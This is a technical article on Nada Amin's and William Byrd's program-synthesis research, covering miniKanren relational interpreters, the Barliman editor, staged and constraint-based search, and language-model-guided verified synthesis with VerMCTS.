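# Nada Amin and program synthesis: miniKanren, Barliman and search guided by language models

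## How can running an interpreter backwards write a program?

Nada Amin is a computer scientist and associate professor at Harvard University who works on programming languages and on programs that write programs. She studied at MIT, worked at Google on the compiler infrastructure behind Gmail, and earned her doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne, where she was on the team behind the Scala language. She then lectured at Cambridge before moving to Harvard. On her Harvard SEAS page, she says she aims to build intelligent systems that are "correct by construction". This means that their reliability comes from their design, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Nada Amin, Sitan Chen appointed Kempner Institute associate faculty members*, which reported her additional appointment of July 2026. She also co-founded Midspiral, a company that wants to make checking code by logic part of everyday AI-assisted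 programming.

Much of her work belongs to program synthesis, which Gulwani, Polozov and Singh's *Program Synthesis* defines as the automatic search for a program that satisfies a user's intent, expressed as a specification. A specification may be a logical property or a set of tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. More than one program can usually pass the same tests. Kudasov (2026), in *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization*, gives the tests 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16. A synthesizer may answer with x times x, but any other expression that passes satisfies the specification equally well. The synthesizer may also have many expressions to search. With one variable, the constants 0 and 1, addition and multiplication, Kudasov counts several thousand by the third level of nesting.

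William Byrd, who often writes papers with Amin, and others synthesize programs using an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. They write the interpreter in miniKanren, a small logic language that first appeared in the 2005 textbook *The Reasoned Schemer*, and run it backwards. The programmer supplies the results, and a search finds code that produces them. Kudasov calls this the dominant method for synthesis from examples in miniKanren.

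### Relations in place of functions

A function such as addition runs in one direction, taking 1 and 2 and returning 3. A relation is a condition that a group of things either meets or fails to meet, so it has no direction. For example, (1, 2, 3) meets the condition "the first two sum to the third", but (1, 2, 4) does not. In *Relational Programming in miniKanren*, Byrd (2009) writes addition as a relation called `pluso` (by custom the names of relations end in o) and queries it with different arguments unknown. `(pluso 1 2 z)` gives z the value 3, and `(pluso 1 y 3)` performs subtraction, giving y the value 2. With three unknowns, `(pluso x y z)` produces an endless stream of triples, including (3, 4, 7). Relational programming means writing every part of a program so that it can be queried in this way. The same code can then do several jobs. Amin, Byrd and Rompf observe in *Prolog-Style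 Meta-Programming miniKanren* that someone who writes a type checker as a relation might also get a type inferencer, which works out missing types, without extra work.

miniKanren usually sits inside Scheme or its relative Racket and borrows their notation. The operator comes first inside the parentheses, a quote mark means "this is data, not code", and `(cons 'a '(b))` puts a in front of the list (b) to make (a b). A query opens with `run`, then the largest number of answers the programmer wants (a star for all of them), then the names of the unknowns. The result is always a list of answers.

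The basic operation is unification, which programmers write `==`. It makes two terms equal by giving the unknowns on either side values that are no more specific than necessary.

```
(run 1 (x y) (== (cons 3 4) (cons x y)))   =>   ((3 4))
(run 1 (q) (== 5 6))                       =>   ()
```

No value of q makes 5 equal 6, so the second query fails and returns an empty list of answers. The operator `fresh` introduces extra unknowns and joins conditions with "and". The operator `conde` joins them with "or", and each of its branches may contribute answers.

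```
(run 1 (q) (fresh (x) (== 3 x) (== q x)))                   =>   (3)
(run* (x y) (conde ((== 3 x) (== 4 y)) ((== 5 x))))         =>   ((3 4) (5 _.0))
```

The sign `_.0` stands for any value at all, since the second branch puts no condition on y.

A branch can also go on for ever, and then the order of the search matters. Byrd defines a helper, `anyo`, which tries its condition an unlimited number of times, and puts it in the first branch of a `conde`:

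```
(run 5 (q) (conde ((anyo (== #f q))) ((== #t q))))   =>   (#t #f #f #f #f)
```

Prolog, the best-known logic language, exhausts the first branch before it starts the second, so it would produce false (#f) forever and never reach true (#t). miniKanren interleaves the branches. In the step-by-step model in *Visualizing miniKanren Search with a Fine-Grained Small-Step Semantics* (Pfingsten and Hemann, 2025), the search suspends a branch whenever that branch calls a relation, and switches to the other. Few programmers would predict the resulting order of answers. For one small query about animals, Prolog produces turtle, cat, dog, fish, which is their order in the source code, while miniKanren produces fish, turtle, dog, cat. But *Certified Semantics for Relational Programming* (2020) proves that the search is sound and complete, which means that every answer it produces is correct and that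 it eventually produces every correct answer, though there is no upper limit on how long that takes.

### An interpreter as a relation

An ordinary interpreter is a function that takes an expression and an environment, the list of variables with their current values, and returns the value of the expression. In 2012 Byrd, Holk and Friedman, in *miniKanren, Live and Untagged*, showed step by step how to turn such a function, written in Scheme, into a relation between an expression, an environment and a value. This relation is called a relational interpreter, and later papers call theirs `evalo`.

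Each rule of the interpreted language becomes one branch of a `conde`. For quoted data, the expression has the form `(quote v)` and the value is v. For a variable, the expression is a symbol, and the environment pairs that symbol with the value. A function call `(e1 e2)` uses `evalo` three more times: e1 must evaluate to a function, e2 must evaluate to an argument, and the function's body, in an environment that now includes the argument, must evaluate to the value of the whole call. None of these branches depends on which of the three terms (expression, environment or value) the programmer knows.

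Ballantyne, Sanna and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-stage Relational Programming*, a paper that Amin co-wrote, give a very small case of code with a piece missing:

```
(run 1 (p q) (evalo `((,p (x) x) #t) '() q))   =>   ((lambda #t))
```

The backquote marks the start of fixed code, and the comma inserts an unknown into it. Here the programmer has left both the word before `(x)` and the program's result unknown. The search finds that the missing word is `lambda`, Scheme's keyword for making a function, and that the program evaluates to true.

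The whole expression can also be unknown. In *A Unified Approach to Solving Seven Programming Problems (Functional Pearl)*, Byrd, Ballantyne and colleagues (2017) specified only the value, the list (I love you), and had miniKanren generate 99,000 Racket expressions that evaluate to it. These range from simple expressions such as `(cons 'I '(love you))` to complicated nested functions.

### Filling a hole in append

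For a more useful task, the programmer writes a sketch, a program with some parts left as holes. Ballantyne and colleagues take `append`, the function that joins two lists. If the first list, xs, is empty, the result is the second list, ys. Otherwise the function joins the rest of xs to ys and puts the first element of xs in front. Suppose the programmer has written all of this except the expression for that first element:

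```
(define (append xs ys)
  (if (null? xs)
      ys
      (cons ,e (append (cdr xs) ys))))
```

`(null? xs)` is true when `xs` is empty, `(cdr xs)` is `xs` without its first element, and `,e` is the hole. Three tests make up the specification.

| Test | Required result | What the hole must produce |
|---|---|---|
| `(append '() '())` | `()` | nothing, since the program never reaches it |
| `(append '(a) '(b))` | `(a b)` | a, when xs is (a) |
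| `(append '(c d) '(e f))` | `(c d e f)` | c, when xs is (c d), and then d, when xs is (d) |

The query hands `evalo` the definition and the three calls as the expression, and the three required results as the value. In outline, with capitals in place of the code above:

```
(run 1 (e)
  (evalo `(letrec (DEFINITION) (list CALL-1 CALL-2 CALL-3))
         initial-env
         '(() (a b) (c d e f))))
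=>   ((car xs))
```

`(car xs)` is Scheme for the first element of xs, which is the missing piece.

The first test passes whatever e is. In the second, xs is not empty, so the interpreter reaches the `cons`. The recursive call returns (b) and the whole result must equal (a b), so unification requires e to have the value a when xs is (a) and ys is (b). That condition is another use of `evalo`, with an unknown expression, and the branches of the interpreter supply candidates. The branch for quoted data supplies `(quote a)`, the constant a, and the branch for `car` leads to `(car xs)`. Both pass the second test, so a programmer who had written only these two tests could have received either.

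The third test evaluates the hole twice. If the hole contains `(quote a)`, the program builds (a a e f), and the candidate fails because a does not unify with c. Any other constant would fail too, because the same expression has to produce c the first time and d the second. `(car xs)` does this, but so would many other expressions, and `run 1` stops at the first one it finds.

Constants cause more trouble when the hole is larger. Byrd and colleagues left the whole body of `append` unknown and gave two tests, the longer of which joins (1) to (2). The search first returned `(if (null? ys) ys '(1 2))`, which has the expected output copied into it. When they barred the numbers in the tests from appearing in the definition, the search returned a function that handles a first list of one element but not of two, because it never calls itself. With four tests, the last joining (1 2) to (3 4), it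 returned a correct recursive definition with one unnecessary check for an empty second list. Byrd and colleagues explain that, given enough examples, the recursive program is simpler than any program tailored to them, so the search finds it first. Four tests were enough for `append`, but the method doesn't show how many another function needs.

A query without answers can be just as informative. Byrd and colleagues wrote half of a function `remove`, which should delete a symbol from a list. In the branch for a matching element, they put `(cons A B)`, with A and B as holes. But `cons` always returns a non-empty list, and removing foo from (foo) must leave the empty list. The query returned no answers almost at once. Because the search is complete, this amounts to a proof that no way of filling the holes satisfies the tests, so the programmer learns of the mistake before finishing the program.

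### Unknown inputs, proofs and quines

The unknowns need not be in the program text. Ballantyne and colleagues put the finished definition of `append` inside `evalo`, make its two arguments unknown, and name the resulting relation `appendo`. The query `(run* (xs ys) (appendo xs ys '(a b c)))` then finds every way of splitting the list (a b c) in two:

- and (a b c)
- (a) and (b c)
- (a b) and (c)
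- (a b c) and

The search then stops, which shows that there is no fifth answer. Getting it to stop takes some care. When Byrd and colleagues first asked what goes in front of (d e) to make (a b c d e), the unknown stood for an expression. Infinitely many expressions evaluate to (a b c), so a request for all answers never finished. A request for two returned the quoted list and a call to a function that returns the same list. Byrd and colleagues then put a quote mark in front of the unknown so that it stood for a list, and the query ended with a single answer.

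Behind all these examples is a general reduction of finding to checking, as *Typed Embedding of miniKanren for Functional Conversion* (2025) puts it: a relation that checks whether a sequence of points is a path through a graph can also list the paths. Byrd and colleagues apply the idea to logic. They write a small proof checker in Racket, an ordinary function that takes a proof and returns true if each step is valid. A proof is a list with a conclusion, the assumptions, the name of a rule and the proofs of whatever that rule needs. There are three rules:

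- a proposition holds if it is among the assumptions;
- B follows from A together with "A implies B";
- "A implies B" follows if B has a proof once A joins the assumptions.

They then run the checker inside `evalo` and require its result to be true. They specify the proof's assumptions (A, "A implies B" and "B implies C") and its conclusion, C, and leave the rest of the proof unknown. The search returns the full proof, which derives B and then C. With a different conclusion and no assumptions, the same query returns a proof that implication is transitive. miniKanren's search finds both proofs, so no one had to write a theorem prover.

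Such a prover is exactly as strict as its checker. Byrd and colleagues illustrate the risk with another of their seven problems, in which they run a second interpreter inside the first. Suppose this inner interpreter recognizes a function by looking for the word `lambda`, one parameter and a body, but never checks that nothing comes after them. This is harmless for code that people write, but when the interpreter runs backwards, the search can produce functions with arbitrary junk after the body, which real Racket would not treat the same way. They prevent this with a pattern that specifies the entire form.

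The shortest query uses one unknown as both the expression and its value: `(run 1 (q) (evalo q '() q))`. An answer is a program that evaluates to itself, known as a quine. Programmers have long written quines by hand as a puzzle. After seeing Byrd and Friedman run an interpreter backwards at a conference, Stuart Halloway suggested that it ought to generate quines, and in 2012 Byrd and colleagues reported that it did. Their query returned the classic Scheme quine, a function applied to a quoted copy of its own text. They also generated "twines", pairs of different programs that each evaluate to the other.

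The quines from relational interpreters come from the 2012 paper. The seven problems, including the synthesis of `append` and the proof checker, come from the 2017 paper by Byrd, Michael Ballantyne, Gregory Rosenblatt and Matthew Might. Amin is an author of neither, though she is among the people thanked for comments in the 2017 paper. By 2017 the method could write a whole recursive function about the size of `append` but not much larger, because the search space grows exponentially with the size of the smallest correct program.

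## What could the Barliman editor do, and how was its kind of search made faster?

Even a search that writes functions little larger than `append` might help a programmer, though it cannot replace one. Byrd built an experimental text editor, Barliman, to test whether even modest or slow synthesis can be useful as part of a conversation with the programmer, according to the editor's documentation, *Barliman* (2016). He set up the project in May 2016, and Greg Rosenblatt, later a co-author of the 2017 paper, joined in June, as Rosenblatt recalls in Normand's *Greg Rosenblatt Clojure/conj 2016 Speaker Interview* (2016). Amin was not one of the developers, but the documentation acknowledges her among many others, and its list of plans includes her idea of reporting the deepest point that a failed search reached, as a hint about what went wrong.

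### Testing an unfinished program

The programmer types a definition in one pane of the editor and up to six tests in others. A comma and a capital letter, such as `,A`, mark a hole. After every edit Barliman starts its search again, and it attempts three things:

- to fill the holes so that every test passes, and show the finished definition in a pane named "Best Guess";
- to prove that the unfinished definition contradicts a test;
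- to prove that a partly written test agrees or disagrees with a definition that is complete or nearly so.

A test stays black as long as some way of filling the holes would satisfy it, and turns red when none would.

The documentation shows a programmer writing `append` in an early version of Barliman from June 2016. The programmer starts with three tests, the first of which joins two empty lists, and then types a definition with four holes. Barliman fills all four correctly in a second or less.

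In the next example, the programmer has mistakenly typed `(cdr l)` instead of `(car l)` in front of the result. Three holes remain, so an ordinary editor could not run any tests yet. In Barliman, the second and third tests turn red because no expressions in the three holes would make either pass.

Such a proof can be quick because the search works from the outside in. Byrd and colleagues explain that it compares the expected result with the outer shape of an expression before it considers anything inside, so one mismatch rules out every expression of that shape. They also show how to locate a mistake, such as the `cons` in their unfinished `remove`. They ran the tests one at a time, and only one failed. That test passed when they replaced the whole of `(cons A B)` with a single hole, which indicated that the `cons` was the mistake. They did this by hand and suggested that an editor could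 do it automatically.

Black text is weaker evidence than red. In the documentation's third example, the programmer has written that `append` returns l when l is empty, though it should return the second list, s. All three tests stay black. When both lists are empty, l and s are the same, and in the other two tests the remaining holes can be filled in ways that make up for the error. The mistake shows only when the programmer adds a fourth test. Any test that joins an empty list to a non-empty one would reveal it, but someone has to think of writing it. According to the documentation, no finite number of tests can prove a definition correct in general, and later versions would ideally accept general properties as well. One suggested property of `append` is that the length of the result equals the combined length of the two lists.

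The last example has only one hole, which should contain `(cdr l)`. Barliman searches for a minute or two without finding it before the programmer gives up. If the programmer types `(cdr ,B)` instead, Barliman fills in the `l` immediately. The number of holes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a search will be, since an earlier example with four holes took only a second. According to the documentation, trying the smallest expressions first might help.

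According to the documentation, other searches in Barliman could take hours and tens of gigabytes of memory to synthesize a small fragment of code. With six tests, it ran eight copies of Scheme at once. Its default language, a small part of Scheme, has no static types (labels such as "list of numbers" that a tool can check without running the program), so the search could not use them to rule out candidates. To use Barliman with another language, someone first had to write that language's rules in miniKanren. That is manageable for a small part of Scheme but a serious obstacle for all of JavaScript or Ruby. The search is slower still for languages whose programs change stored values.

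Rosenblatt told Normand that the editor was "not ready for serious use yet". The documentation has worked examples but no trial with programmers, so it does not show whether slow synthesis saves them time. According to the documentation, the programmer has little to lose, because a successful search completes some code or finds a mistake, and after a failed one the programmer carries on typing as in any other editor. Asked how programming editors would look ten years later, Rosenblatt hoped for assistants that write most of a program from logical statements and examples, and that ask for more examples when something is unclear.

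### Changing the order of the search by hand

The simplest way to speed up such a search is to change the interpreter. With a plain relational interpreter, Byrd and colleagues could synthesize only small parts of `append` in a reasonable time. They synthesized the whole body only after tuning the interpreter by hand.

Their most important change was to the order in which the interpreter evaluates a function call. An interpreter normally evaluates the function's arguments first and then its body. If an argument is a hole, the interpreter has to guess an expression for it before there is anything to check the guess against. The tuned interpreter first evaluates the arguments that are at least partly known, then the body, and finally the arguments that are entirely unknown.

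Byrd and colleagues illustrate this with a function that pairs its two arguments. The first argument is a hole, e, the second is a variable, x, with the value 7, and the result should be the pair of 5 and 6. The tuned interpreter evaluates x and then the body, which gives a pair whose second part is 7 instead of 6, so the query fails before the search tries any expression for e. The new order is safe because the interpreted language has no side effects, so evaluating e cannot change the value of x.

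Byrd and colleagues also made several smaller changes. The search postpones choices where more than one branch is likely to succeed, because other parts of the program may settle them. A version of the search that abandons very deep branches runs first, and the complete search starts only if that finds nothing. The condition of an `if` must evaluate to true or false, although Racket would also accept 5 as true. They also adjusted by hand how much effort the search spends on each kind of expression.

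### Generating code for the known part

This tuning reduces guesswork, but the interpreter still repeats a lot of work. Whenever `evalo` reaches an expression, it has to check whether the expression is a quoted value, a variable, an `if`, a function call or something else. In the `append` sketch, everything except one hole is fixed, yet the interpreter identifies the same `if` and `cons` again for every test and every candidate. Ballantyne and colleagues judge in *Multi-stage Relational Programming* that this overhead makes relational interpreters impractical for most applications.

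Their remedy is staging, a technique that programmers had long used in functional languages. First, the interpreter processes the program text that is already known and generates miniKanren code with the same meaning. Then miniKanren runs this code and searches for whatever is still unknown. When they staged a complete `append`, the generated code tested directly whether the first list was empty, and ran about as fast as a relation written by hand.

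Staging is harder in miniKanren than in a functional language because a condition can have several answers, while the first stage has to deliver one program. Ballantyne and colleagues give the programmer four annotations to control this:

| Annotation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `staged` | runs a condition in the first stage |
| `later` | postpones a condition inside a `staged` one to the second stage |
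| `gather` | if there are several possible answers, generates code for each and includes them all as branches |
| `fallback` | if there are several possible answers, leaves the whole condition to the ordinary interpreter in the second stage |

Their staged interpreter uses `later` for calling functions, since a function that calls itself forever would otherwise keep the first stage from ending. It uses `gather` where the program text is known but a value is not. Take a small language in which `(or a b)` has the value of a, unless a is false, in which case it has the value of b. The program is `(or x #t)`, and x is unknown. In outline, the first stage generates this code, in which `=/=` means "must differ from":

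```
(conde
  [(== x #f)  (== result #t)]
  [(=/= x #f) (== result x)])
```

If x is false, the result is true; otherwise, the result is x. The second stage no longer needs to recognize an `or`.

With a hole in the program, preparing every branch would be hopeless, because infinitely many expressions could go there. This is where the interpreter uses `fallback`. For the program `(or (or #f ,e) #f)`, the first stage generates, again in outline:

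```
(fresh (inner)
  (ORDINARY-INTERPRETER e inner)
  (conde
    [(== inner #f)   (== result #f)]
    [(=/= result #f) (== inner result)]))
```

The line in capitals stands for a call to the ordinary interpreter, which finds an expression e and its value, `inner`. The rest is ready-made code for the two known `or`s around it. `fallback` looks for a second answer to decide whether to postpone a condition. If the first stage finds only one answer, `fallback` uses it, and if the first stage finds two, `fallback` stops looking and postpones the condition.

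Deleting all four annotations leaves an ordinary relational interpreter. As long as the first stage ends, the staged and ordinary versions should produce the same answers, though perhaps in a different order. A programmer can therefore get the slow version right first and then add annotations. In an earlier design, programmers had to check for themselves which terms were known. On the wiki of WG 2.11, a working group on program generation, Amin writes that she presented staged miniKanren at a meeting in Odense, and that she, Ballantyne, Sanna and Byrd afterwards added the features for handling several answers.

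### How much faster is it?

Ballantyne and colleagues compared staged and unstaged versions of about two dozen tasks. They ran each benchmark once on a 2021 MacBook Pro, with a five-minute limit. When a query finished too quickly to time, they repeated it up to 10,000 times within the run.

With staging, the search solved two tasks in under two seconds that it could not solve in five minutes without it. One was to complete a Fibonacci function that carries two running values from step to step. Three expressions and the two starting values were missing, and there were seven examples. The search took 1.8 seconds to find that the function should start with 0 and 1 and replace the pair of values a1 and a2 with a2 and a1 + a2. The sketch came with complete definitions of addition and subtraction, which the first stage had turned into fast code, so candidates that used them were quick to check.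 The other task was the third and longest of three logical proofs, which took 1.1 seconds.

Among the tasks that finished both ways, the gains depended on how much of the program was known:

- Queries on complete functions, such as finding an input that gives a certain output, became 7 to 87 times faster.
- Queries that ran a second interpreter or checker inside the first became 6 to 178 times faster. The largest gain was in synthesizing a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings.
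- Sketches and programs with ready-made helper functions became 2 to 49 times faster.

The hole in `append` was near the bottom of the last group. A hundred repetitions took 84 milliseconds with staging and 201 without, a saving of about 1.2 milliseconds each. But generating the code took 9 milliseconds, so staging saves time overall only from about the eighth repetition. This matters for an editor like Barliman, where each change to the definition would require new code. The preparation time is negligible for hard searches such as the Fibonacci task, which needed 43 milliseconds. Staging slowed one task from 237 to 288 milliseconds because the argument it relied on was unknown in that query.

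Ballantyne and colleagues also compared their interpreter with the hand-tuned one from 2017:

| Task | Unstaged | Staged | Hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof (C from three assumptions) | 0.022 s | 0.001 s | 0.20 s |
| Second proof (implication is transitive) | 0.554 s | 0.059 s | 9.12 s |
| Fibonacci with three holes | over 5 min | 1.797 s | 11.11 s |
| Quine that uses the backquote | 25.6 s | 1.7 s | 119.8 s |

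The staged interpreter was 6 to 200 times faster than the hand-tuned one. The paper calls the comparison imprecise, since the two interpreters cover somewhat different parts of Racket and run on different versions of Scheme and miniKanren. Even without staging, the new interpreter was about 5 to 16 times faster than the hand-tuned one on three of the four tasks, so staging cannot account for the whole difference. On the Fibonacci task, the hand-tuned interpreter was faster than the unstaged one, and hand-tuning alone cut a search of more than five minutes to 11 seconds. Since tuning changes the order of the search and staging makes each step faster, an interpreter could use both, but the benchmarks do not include that combination.

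### Fewer candidates and earlier failures

Staging does not shrink the number of expressions that could fill a hole. Two papers from July 2026 approach this problem in different ways.

Kudasov, of Innopolis University in Russia, brings bottom-up enumeration, a standard technique in other synthesizers, into miniKanren. This technique builds small expressions first and combines them into larger ones. It runs each expression on the test inputs and keeps only the first that produces a given set of outputs. For example, x times x and (x times 1) times x always give the same outputs, so the search discards whichever comes second and never uses it to build larger expressions. Kudasov's version keeps the surviving expressions in one shared list, which every part of the search can reuse.

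He compared this with a miniKanren search that also discards duplicates but starts a new list at every level of nesting. Sharing the list made the search 9 to 99 times faster on six of eight harder arithmetic targets. For x⁶ + 1, the time fell from 139 milliseconds to 1.4. The search was slower on the other two, taking 2 seconds instead of 0.14 to find (1 + x)⁴ and failing to find (1 + x)⁵ in 30 seconds, though the older search found it in 6.6. The shared list puts long products of x before most sums, so the first expression equal to (1 + x)⁴ is number 243,158. The speedups therefore depend heavily on where an answer falls in the order. They also come from single runs, though the older search had the advantage of being given the right depth for each target in advance.

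None of this speeds up Barliman yet. Kudasov's method runs complete candidates through an ordinary interpreter outside miniKanren, while a relational interpreter evaluates a candidate while building it. He leaves open whether the search could efficiently compare the outputs of candidates evaluated this way.

Where Kudasov discards duplicates, Sanna, Byrd and Amin (2026), in *CHRKANREN*, try to detect impossible candidates sooner. They work with constraints, conditions that miniKanren keeps on record while it searches and checks when it has enough information. miniKanren has long had a few built in, such as "x is a number", but adding new ones usually meant changing the language's implementation. In chrKanren, programmers write their own as rules. One of the examples asks for an expression q such that `(cons q 2)` evaluates to the pair of 1 and 3:

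```
(run 1 (q) (evalo  `(cons ,q 2) '() '(1 . 3)))   ;; runs forever
(run 1 (q) (eval^o `(cons ,q 2) '() '(1 . 3)))   =>   ()
```

No q satisfies this query, because it requires 2 to evaluate to 3. The ordinary `evalo` handles q first and finds endlessly many expressions that evaluate to 1, each of which then fails on the second part. `eval^o` is an interpreter made of constraint rules. One rule splits the problem into "q evaluates to 1" and "2 evaluates to 3". The second condition contains no unknowns, so the system checks it immediately and the query fails. The hand-tuned interpreter of 2017 avoided a similar problem by evaluating arguments in a special order, while `eval^o` avoids it by applying each rule as soon as the information it needs is available.

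Types can work in the same way. When a type checker is simply added to an ordinary relational interpreter, the interpreter builds whole candidates and the checker then rejects the badly typed ones. If the checker is a constraint instead, it can reject a candidate that is still being built. Sanna and colleagues demonstrate this with a well-known expression that calls itself forever, which the type rules reject before the interpreter starts. This could help with one of Barliman's weaknesses, its lack of types to narrow the search, at least for languages that have a type system.

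The rules can also describe data. In *Beyond Cons* (2025), the same three researchers had extended miniKanren with constraints about sets, so that two sets count as equal when they have the same members. That extension needed a purpose-built interpreter, but in chrKanren they could write the rules for set equality as an ordinary user would. They have not yet measured chrKanren's speed, and it still lacks well-known techniques for matching rules efficiently. It can end some searches that used to run forever, but nobody has shown that it makes an ordinary synthesis task faster.

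## How did neural networks and language models join the search?

A programmer asked to turn the list (1) into (1 1 1) would expect the program to start with `cons`, which builds lists, rather than `car`, which takes them apart. miniKanren's interleaving search alternates between the two branches without favoring the likelier one. In *Neural Guided Constraint Logic Programming for Program Synthesis* (2018), Zhang, Rosenblatt and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the branch instead. Byrd co-wrote the paper, but Amin did not.

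### A network that picks the next branch

Ordinary miniKanren stores its unfinished branches in suspended computations that other programs can't inspect. Zhang and colleagues wrote a version that displays every unfinished branch and lets an outside program choose which one to expand.

Each branch consists of a partial program and the constraints on its holes. Suppose the program must turn (1) into (1 1 1) in one test and (a) into (a a a) in another. If the program has the form `(cons D E)`, miniKanren derives that D must produce 1 in the first test and a in the second, while E must produce (1 1) and (a a). The network scores how likely the search is to satisfy each constraint. It averages the scores of constraints that must hold together and takes the highest score among alternatives. The search then expands the branch with the best overall score. This leaves the network less to infer, because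 miniKanren has already determined which part of each example matters for which hole.

miniKanren also supplied the training data. With the program, its input and its output all unknown, `evalo` generates endless working examples, and Zhang and colleagues used 500 problems made in this way. They knew the right program for each, so they could train the network on the correct choice at every step.

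They tested two designs. A recurrent network reads each constraint separately, as a sequence of symbols, and treats all unknowns as the same symbol. A graph network reads the constraints together and can tell when two of them share an unknown. For comparison, they trained a recurrent network that reads only the examples and the partial program, and RobustFill, a network that writes the whole program directly.

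The first column of results below gives the share of 100 new problems that each method solved. The other columns give the largest N that each method managed on three families of programs: repeating a symbol N times, dropping the last of N elements, and moving the last of N elements to the front. The test language has no `if`, so each N needs its own program, which grows with N.

| Method | New problems solved | Repeat | Drop last | Move to front |
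|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain miniKanren | 27% | 6 | 2 | none |
| miniKanren with Barliman's hand-tuning | 82% | 11 | 3 | none |
| Recurrent network, no constraints | 93% | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Graph network, constraints | 88% | 20 or more | 6 | 6 |
| Recurrent network, constraints | 99% | 20 or more | 6 | 5 |
| RobustFill | 100% | 3 | 1 | none |

The gain over hand-tuning did not come from searching longer. On the new problems, the recurrent network with constraints made at most 200 choices and never took longer than 11 minutes, while the unguided searches had up to 30 minutes each.

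RobustFill did best on problems like those in its training and worst on larger ones. The longest training program took 22 steps to build, while a program that repeats a symbol 20 times takes 64. The networks that took constraints as input did much better on the larger problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because constraints grow more slowly than the programs they belong to. But specialized search could still be far faster. Myth, a synthesizer that uses types, solved each repetition problem in under 15 milliseconds, though it failed on the other two families of problems.

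The network also weakens miniKanren's completeness guarantee, because a search that always expands the highest-scoring candidate might never expand the right one.

### Language models as guides for symbolic search

A language model is a much larger network, trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. No published system appears to use a language model to steer miniKanren itself. When Kudasov listed related work in July 2026, he still used the 2018 paper as his example of neural guidance.

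Researchers have, however, used language models to guide other symbolic searches. One difficulty is that a search may make millions of choices, and a language model is too slow to run for each one. *Narcissus* (2026) proposes having the model generate a set of candidate programs once, before the search starts. The search then uses these candidates to score each way of filling a hole, taking into account the partial program around it. The scores may change the order of the search but must leave every possibility reachable, so that poor candidates may delay finding a solution but not prevent it.

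Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, use a language model's next-token probabilities to decide what a search tries first. Their specifications are logical properties, and the search drops a partial program as soon as no continuation can satisfy them. Suppose the model starts a function `insert` by returning the empty list whenever the input list is empty. If the specification requires the result to contain the inserted element, the search drops this partial program, much as Barliman turned a test red before the program was complete.

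With an open model of 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training), this method solved 30 of 32 benchmarks. The model alone solved none, and the best version without a language model solved 22. The symbolic part could therefore solve most of the benchmarks by itself, and adding the model raised the total by eight. A theorem prover proved 17 of the 30 solutions correct automatically, and the researchers proved the other 13 by hand.

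### How VerMCTS works

In VerMCTS, the language model writes the program itself, from left to right, and a verifier determines which partial programs the search extends. *Verified Multi-Step Synthesis using Large Language Models and Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Brandfonbrener, Raja and colleagues, 2024) first described the method, under the name VMCTS. A later version, *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024), was a poster at a NeurIPS workshop the same year. Amin and Byrd co-wrote both papers.

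A typical task has several parts that depend on each other. The model must write a data type for arithmetic expressions, a function that evaluates them, an optimizer that removes additions of 0, and a proof that the optimizer never changes an expression's value. If the model writes all of this at once, one early mistake spoils the rest.

Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through game-playing programs, breaks such a task into a series of choices. In VerMCTS, a state is the prompt together with the program so far, and an action adds a piece of text to the end. The reward is 1 for a complete program that the verifier accepts and -1 for one that it rejects. An incomplete program earns 0. The search repeats the following round until it has a full solution:

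1. Starting from the prompt, it moves down the tree, always to the child with the highest selection score, until it reaches a node without children.
2. The language model extends that node's program by one line in Dafny or one command in Coq. It keeps adding more until the verifier can judge the result.
3. If the verifier rejects the extended program, the node scores -1 and the extension never enters the tree. If the verifier accepts it, the node scores +1 and gains two children. One is the extended program, and the other, called a widen node, is a copy of the program without the extension.
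4. The search adds the score to the records of the node and of every node above it.

A widen node lets the search return to the same point and get a different continuation from the model. Without it, the search would have to either keep the first continuation that passes or add many alternatives to the tree at once.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example of each judgment. Dafny cannot yet check the line `datatype Expr =`, so the model continues. With the constructor `Const(val: int)` added, it is a valid data type and passes. The third example is an evaluator with a `reads` clause that does not belong there. The mistake is near the top of the function, but the search detects it only after the model has written the whole function. In ordinary game search, a program estimates how promising a position is by playing on to the end, often many times. VerMCTS needs only one more checkable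 piece and a call to the verifier, which usually takes much less computation than having the model finish the program.

### Is a rejected beginning always hopeless?

The argument for this shortcut is that the verifier's score is an upper bound on a partial program's value, meaning the average final reward if the model simply kept writing. A program that passes scores +1, the highest possible value. A program that fails scores -1, which is also its value if nothing written later can repair it. The score may therefore be too high for a program that later reaches a dead end, but on average it is never too low.

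This depends on failures being permanent, which is not always true in Dafny. According to the dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual*, the order in which a program introduces its functions, lemmas and types is irrelevant, so a function may call a helper that appears further down. If the verifier checks the program before the model has written the helper, it will find a call to an unknown function, an error that adding the helper would fix. If VerMCTS counts this as a failure, the score is lower than the program's true value and the bound does not hold. A failure involving the `reads` clause is permanent, because text added after a finished function cannot change what is inside it. Coq processes commands in order, so a definition that uses an unknown name stays wrong whatever follows.

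The algorithm itself also has an exception. It scores a node -1 if the model reaches its step limit without producing anything the verifier can judge, even though nobody has shown that the program is wrong.

The harm is probably small in the tasks that Brandfonbrener and colleagues used, since their prompts ask for definitions before the functions and proofs that need them. It would matter more for a model that tends to write the main function before its helpers. In either case, an unjustified rejection can only make the search miss a solution; it cannot make the verifier accept a program that fails its checks.

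### When the search goes back

The selection score balances two aims, continuing programs that have done well and trying those that have had few chances:

```
selection score = (sum of scores) / N  +  p × c × sqrt( ln(N_parent) / N )
```

N is the number of visits to the node and N_parent is the number of visits to its parent. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The prior p is 1 for ordinary nodes and lower for widen nodes, so that the search tends to go deeper at first.

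In this example, c = 3 and p = 0.1 for widen nodes, and the parent has had four visits. Three went to an ordinary child, which scored +1, +1 and -1. The widen node counts as visited once, with an average score of 0.

- The ordinary node gets 1/3 + 3 × sqrt(1.386/3), or about 2.37.
- The widen node gets 0 + 0.1 × 3 × sqrt(1.386/1), or about 0.35.

The search continues with the ordinary node. Now suppose the parent has had 20 visits and the ordinary node has scored +1 once and -1 eighteen times.

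- The ordinary node gets -17/19 + 3 × sqrt(2.996/19), or about 0.30.
- The widen node gets 0 + 0.1 × 3 × sqrt(2.996/1), or about 0.52.

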